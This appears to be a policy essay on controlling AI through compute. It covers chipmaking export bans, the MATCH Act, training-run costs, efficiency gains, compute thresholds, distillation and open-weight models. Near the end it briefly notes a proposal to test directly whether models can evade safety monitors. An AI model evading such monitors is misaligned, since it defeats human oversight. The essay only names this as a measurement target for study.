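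Size and number explain much of the difference. Inspectors could visit every EUV machine in the world, and ASML's engineers already work in its customers' factories. Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and no one could check millions of them by hand. AI chips have several of the features that made computers impossible to control in the 1990s, though not the low price.

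EUV machines are harder to smuggle than chips, even though their high price rewards smuggling and one would be worth far more to SMIC than ASML charges for it. Only a few companies own them, and a machine's disappearance would shut down part of a factory. Smugglers can move chips worth the same amount in hundreds of small lots without any customer losing a production line. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in a single quarter of 2025.

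A stolen EUV machine would be very hard to use without ASML's support. It would arrive in pieces, without the people who know how to align the optics, and it would need spare parts that only ASML and its suppliers make. Smuggled chips require much less support. Nvidia would not service a cluster of them, but it is unclear how much this matters, because other engineers may be able to repair them.

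Immersion DUV machines are also large, expensive and dependent on ASML, but China has hundreds of them because the rules let most companies buy them. These traits protect only against smuggling. CNAS says banned companies can also get machines illegally from companies that are still allowed to buy them. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many machines have changed hands this way.

### Did the ban work, or did the effort move?

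AEI and CNAS both think the EUV ban worked and that the gap is in the controls on older machines. SMIC's densest process fits only half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's, and reaching even that density results in low yields. Seven years after the ban, China still cannot make the most advanced chips in volume. On this view, governments should extend the ban to the older machines that SMIC uses in place of EUV.

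The opposite view is that the ban mainly changed where China spends its effort. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* argues that each ban gives China more reason to make its own equipment, which weakens the next round of controls. The controls have also given Huawei a captive home market, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). China protects that market further by refusing to let in most of the H200s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

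CNAS replies that new restrictions can't create an ambition that China already has. The House committee found that a Chinese plan from 2015, before any of the broad controls, called for Chinese-made immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. This answers only half of the objection, because the controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy domestic machines.

Both views fit the evidence better when applied to different capabilities. The ban on EUV machines could not have kept 7 nm chips from China for long, because older machines can print them. Those machines are already good enough for uses that need only a few thousand such chips, including many weapons, because high costs and low yields hardly matter at that scale. Costs and yields matter a great deal for training and running AI models, which takes enormous quantities of chips. China's output from the older machines is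 less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, so they have not replaced the EUV machines it cannot buy.

However, the EUV ban explains only part of the gap. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's, and the difference in transistor density directly accounts for only a factor of two. Poor yields and small dies add to that, but the shortage of HBM is the larger constraint this year, and it is due in large part to a separate control that began only in December 2024. Memory is an unusual barrier compared with costly inputs, because HBM stacks are small and made in the millions, and Chinese companies have both stockpiled and smuggled them. The barrier has held so far because HBM is hard to make and smugglers would have to bring in so much of it. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of more than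 $40 billion, its output would still be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### The MATCH Act

Fifteen members of Congress from both parties have introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to close the gap in controls on older machines. It would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines and other chokepoint tools to China and stop manufacturers from servicing the ones already there. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. If they did not, the United States would impose stricter controls by itself. It has a legal means of doing so because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from its Californian subsidiary Cymer.

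The ban on servicing could work faster than a ban on sales, which leaves China with several hundred machines. CNAS writes that these could last for up to 30 years with proper care. It also cites an expert who said the machines need maintenance from ASML about every six months, and concludes that the fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. One expert's estimate is weak support for that conclusion. Chinese engineers have reportedly already modified ASML machines on their own to make 7 nm chips, and they would have every reason to learn to maintain them too. But China has few experienced lithography engineers, and those who kept old machines running could not also work on new ones.

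AEI would go further and base controls on what a machine can do, such as how accurately it lines up one layer with the next, rather than on who buys it or what the buyer promises to make. This would remove the advantage of buying through an unlisted company. China could still order restricted components separately through other countries and assemble the machine itself. AEI accepts this risk but thinks assembly would be much slower and harder than buying a complete machine.

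The Dutch government opposes the measure, and ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Both AEI and CNAS expect China to retaliate, and its hold on rare earths gives it an obvious way to do so.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, describes China's objections. The measures were the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The last of these would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported such restrictions for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim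 Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, apparently the same ones. Congress had yet to publish the final text and vote on it.

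## Does the cost of frontier training runs protect what they produce?

Bans on chips and chipmaking machines hold back a country's AI only if strong models take enormous numbers of chips to train. The newest models still do, but matching a model from two or three years ago may take very few, and someone who copies a finished model needs no training chips.

### Why compute looks easy to control

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power easier to govern than data and algorithms. A frontier training run is easy to detect because it uses thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them. Anyone with the records can count the operations in a run. And only a few companies make advanced chips or the machines that print them.

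Counting operations is harder in practice. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check them. Software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Meters built into the chips could count operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop these meters, and another four years to get enough into use.

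An architecture is information, so it is much harder to control. It spreads through published papers, engineers who change employers and released models that anyone can take apart. Secrecy gives only a short head start. In September 2024 OpenAI launched its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, but did not publish the method. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 at 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score on a combined index of tests.

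Architecture may also matter less than people assume. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public data sets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better recipes, which include the architecture and training settings, cut the compute needed for a given score 3.7-fold over the period, while better data cut it 12-fold.

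Developers guard their data much more closely than their architectures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable models that anyone can download and found that none came with the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. The Bucy panel thought this kind of know-how was worth protecting, but it is information, and an employee can take it to another company.

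### What a frontier run costs

The most expensive training run of 2017 cost about $600,000, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models. A few years later, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra cost around $100 million each, and if that trend continued, a single run would cost $1 billion by 2027. Heim and Koessler (2024) report in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the computing used in the largest runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

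Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so there is no firm price for a frontier run in 2026. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) that this was far less than outsiders had assumed.

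If a chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second runs at 40 per cent of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. On these assumptions, most of the year's Claude models cost not much more to train than GPT-4, and perhaps less, although they can do far more.

The very largest runs may still be following the old trend, since Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models but not all. In a discussion started by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the commentator Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that Anthropic's next large run would take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. At the same assumed prices, these runs would cost about $420 million and $2.1 billion. None of the figures includes salaries, experiments or failed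 runs.

### The same capability for less

As Toner's distinction between frontier and fixed-capability targets would predict, a capability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has reached it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much cheaper. They used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place all the models on one scale of capability. They then assumed that

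capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gives an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

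A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6³, or about 5 × 10²³, after three years of sixfold yearly gains. Published estimates of the yearly gain range from threefold to sixtyfold (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The last column of the table assumes 100 chips running continuously, each at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after one year | Operations after three years | Time on 100 chips after three years |
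|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 32 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 days |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 77 minutes |

The 77-minute figure is too uncertain to plan around. The fastest estimates can depend heavily on a few models. In an analysis by Scher, leaving out Grok-3 made the trend at one capability level about a fifth less steep on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues are also unsure of their central figure. The three model families they used to estimate k imply gains of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold a year, and they could not explain why the last is so much higher.

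Efficiency also seems to improve more slowly in small runs. In runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, it rose about 44-fold in six years, or only 1.9-fold a year, if the two improvements that Patel and Han measured can be multiplied together. The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell about 2.5-fold a year, partly because chips got cheaper. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, but they accept that this may be wrong. A capability that now takes a huge run might therefore get cheaper quickly at first, then more slowly as the run it needs shrinks.

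The threefold row is enough to make a control on training hard to enforce. A hundred chips would fill about one and a half of Nvidia's current racks, and no plausible inspection system could find every group of machines that small.

### Who gains from better methods

Greater efficiency helps the leading developers as well as those behind them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects that occur together. The *access effect* brings a given capability within reach of more people. The *performance effect* gives everyone, including the developers who already spend the most, a better model for the same money. The biggest spender therefore reaches each new capability first, and has a more capable model by the time others catch up to it.

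The shelf-life formula gives the length of the delay. Suppose the leader and a follower both use the latest methods and both increase their training compute fourfold a year, as the largest developers did after 2010. The follower's delay is the natural logarithm of the leader's compute advantage, divided by the sum of the continuous growth rates of efficiency and compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, those rates are 1.79 and 1.39. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute is therefore 4.61 ÷ 3.18, or about 1.45, years behind.

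| Yearly gain in efficiency | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute | Delay with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
| 6-fold | 9 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 10 months |

Under these assumptions, even a very large advantage in compute delays the follower by only one or two years, compared with the decades that controls on jet engines and EUV machines seem to allow. The delay would be longer if the leader kept its methods secret, or if a chip ban stopped the follower's compute from growing.

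A year or two can still be useful, but only if the biggest spender notices a dangerous capability first and tells others. Those others then have that long to prepare before it spreads, which is the adaptation buffer that Toner wants governments to use.

### Compute thresholds and the models of 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of frontier models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

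According to Kaplan, California's threshold misses most of the Claude models released in 2026. backslashN notes that Anthropic's compute figure includes the later stages of training, so leaving them out does not explain the result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models. He says that relying on it alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

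Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. Ansari reports that some researchers had recommended the opposite, raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. That would have removed most of the year's Claude models from the presumption of systemic risk.

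Even a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would not keep a fixed capability under control for long. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will drop below 10²⁵ in about 25 months at a threefold yearly gain, 15 months at a sixfold gain and 7 months at a sixtyfold gain. A compute threshold meant to control a fixed capability therefore has to fall over time, whereas the old American limit on computer exports had to rise as computers improved. The EU's threshold dates from August 2024. At a sixfold yearly gain, matching a model that was exactly at the threshold then would now take about 1.5 × 10²³ operations.

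A threshold that low would cover many small developers and many harmless models. Heim and Koessler see better methods as a reason to lower thresholds. They see the burden on small developers, and evidence that the models just above the line are safe, as reasons to raise them. They recommend using compute only as a first filter, to decide which models officials should examine more closely. A ban on training above a threshold can tolerate far fewer mistakes than a filter can, because a dangerous model below the line would be legal. Specialised models make this problem worse, since some may be dangerous after very little training.

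Other measures come closer to what worries regulators, but each has its own problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to compress text in the first stage of training. Better models have lower loss, whether the improvement comes from more compute or from better methods, so loss can register progress that a count of operations misses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

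Kaplan's objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a developer rewards a model for good work. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
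| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. The figures also weaken the case for Heim and Koessler's 2024 recommendation to measure only pretraining compute. At the time, later training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, which they thought was too little to matter.

Kaplan would rather combine a capability score, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it begins, but can measure the model's capability score only once the model exists and someone could steal it.

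### Getting the result without paying for the run

A developer can save on training by *distillation*, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). The student benefits from the teacher's expensive training run without repeating it. A compute threshold may not account for that earlier run. The EU's guidance counts the compute a developer uses to generate training data, but it doesn't mention the run that produced the teacher. Ho and colleagues similarly left distilled models out of their estimate of efficiency, because such a model's own training compute gives a misleading picture of what it took to make. Keeping the teacher's weights secret does not prevent distillation, which requires only the answers the teacher gives to customers.

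Most people do not need to train anything, because companies give away strong *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download and run. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) starts a timeline of important releases with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, and five of the six entries for 2025 are Chinese. For each model, Raschka measured how many days after the first closed model with an equal score its weights became public.

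| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 |

These lags somewhat understate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. They count from the day a closed model became public, although its developer may have had it for months. They also measure the gap only on the day an open-weight model is released, and the gap then grows until the next one appears. By 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. But Mozilla found a similar gap using a different measure, the length of task that a model can complete. Closed models led by about 4.4 months, and open models were improving faster.

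Under the previous table's assumptions, with a sixfold gain, a four-month lag corresponds to only a threefold disadvantage in compute. Chinese developers, who release most of the leading open-weight models, probably have a larger disadvantage than that. They may be making up the difference through distillation or more efficient training, or the benchmarks may overstate how capable their models are.

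The cost of the original run is therefore no obstacle to someone who downloads the result. It keeps others out only if everyone who can pay for a frontier run keeps the weights secret. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the coding work that earned Anthropic its revenue. If customers switch to such models, companies will find it harder to recover the cost of frontier runs, and fewer may keep paying for them.

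Users can also get better results from a model by using more computing when they run it, for example by letting a reasoning model work on a question for longer. Limits on training do not cover this computing. Barnett accepts that dangerous results might require so much of it that only large, monitored data centres could supply it. Controls on chips would then still help, but officials would have to watch how people use models as well as how developers train them.

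### One run, any number of copies

A training run has to succeed only once, because the weights it produces can be copied. A state that steals enough fissile material for one nuclear bomb still needs more to build a second. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk and takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits a second.

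A single failure does more damage to controls on training than to controls on uranium. If inspectors miss one shipment of uranium, their controls still limit how many bombs its owner can build, but if one developer anywhere publishes the weights of a dangerous model, controls on training no longer keep that capability from anyone who can run the model. Barnett estimates that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of just a few.

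Governments also couldn't easily reverse the mistake. Inspectors can account for the uranium from a dismantled weapon, but a large training run stores many copies of the weights on different chips. Barnett knows of no method that would let a developer prove to a rival state that it had deleted them all. Barnett therefore thinks governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards.

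Running a model does create a recurring need for chips and electricity. Someone who wants an AI system to do the work of thousands of engineers has to run many copies at once. A shortage of chips limits that user much more than it limits someone who wants help with a single attack.

### A lasting limit needs limits on research

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes what governments would need if they decided to hold back AI development. The plan starts with a ban on training above a compute threshold. Governments would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous.

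The threshold works only as long as dangerous models take large, monitored clusters to train and models below the threshold stay safe. Better methods gradually undermine both conditions, and techniques for spreading one training run over many separate sites would too. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but eventually a single consumer graphics chip might be enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett concludes that a restraint on AI lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research too.

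If Barnett is right, controlling compute buys time, but making the control last requires restricting knowledge too. That is a problem for anyone who chose to control compute because ideas are so hard to contain. Uranium is different because no discovery about bomb design has removed the need for fissile material.

Research restrictions would have some chance of working, because relatively few people can advance the frontier. Governments could track these researchers and interview them regularly, and a secret state programme would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and states that bar inspectors from military data centres might also bar them from classified research. Algorithmic progress is also harder to reverse than the spread of hardware, because a government can collect chips but can't make people forget a method.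 Barnett rates reversing algorithmic progress as almost impossible and reversing the spread of hardware as merely difficult.

AI systems that do research themselves would weaken any control aimed at human researchers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

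Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. At least one leading developer therefore thinks it still benefits from keeping its methods secret.

Plan A, a proposed international agreement, takes the opposite approach to research and would have developers publish their advances in training methods. backslashN explains that this was supposed to be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit the advances. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that reasoning, since developers can train more capable models on smaller clusters than outsiders had thought. One reader concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, and that a pause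 therefore could not last as long.

Nesov replied that everything depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and newer methods need a third as many, training a model of that strength still takes 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair defence of monitoring large clusters today. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same model would take less than 10²⁵ operations by early 2028.

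### Compute still decides who leads

Supporters of compute controls can accept all this and reply that they want to decide who has the strongest models, and never expected to keep old capabilities scarce. Computing power still matters a great deal for that aim. In the equation of Ho and colleagues, a hundredfold advantage in compute adds 0.168 × ln(100), or 0.77 units of capability, which is about three quarters of the 1.05-unit gap between GPT-4 and a version of GPT-5.

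The same equation suggests that if training runs had stopped growing, the frontier would have kept advancing at a little over half its pace. Better methods added about 0.30 units a year, and fourfold growth in compute added 0.168 × ln(4), or about 0.23. The total of 0.53 is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured directly. McCandlish likewise attributes much of the recent improvement to better methods, but insists that compute remains an important foundation for AI research.

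Finding better methods also takes computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas. A government could therefore limit experiments as well as the final run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, have auditors verify the figures, and shift much of the compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI. They don't think that would be enough by itself, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

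How well such a cap would work depends on whether ideas or experiments hold researchers back. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the AI forecaster Tom Davidson argues that research at Anthropic had already become about twice as fast, which rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power must stop progress from accelerating. But a shortage could still stop the acceleration later. The value of some methods may also become clear only in very large runs, in which case limiting the size of runs would slow the discovery of better methods too.
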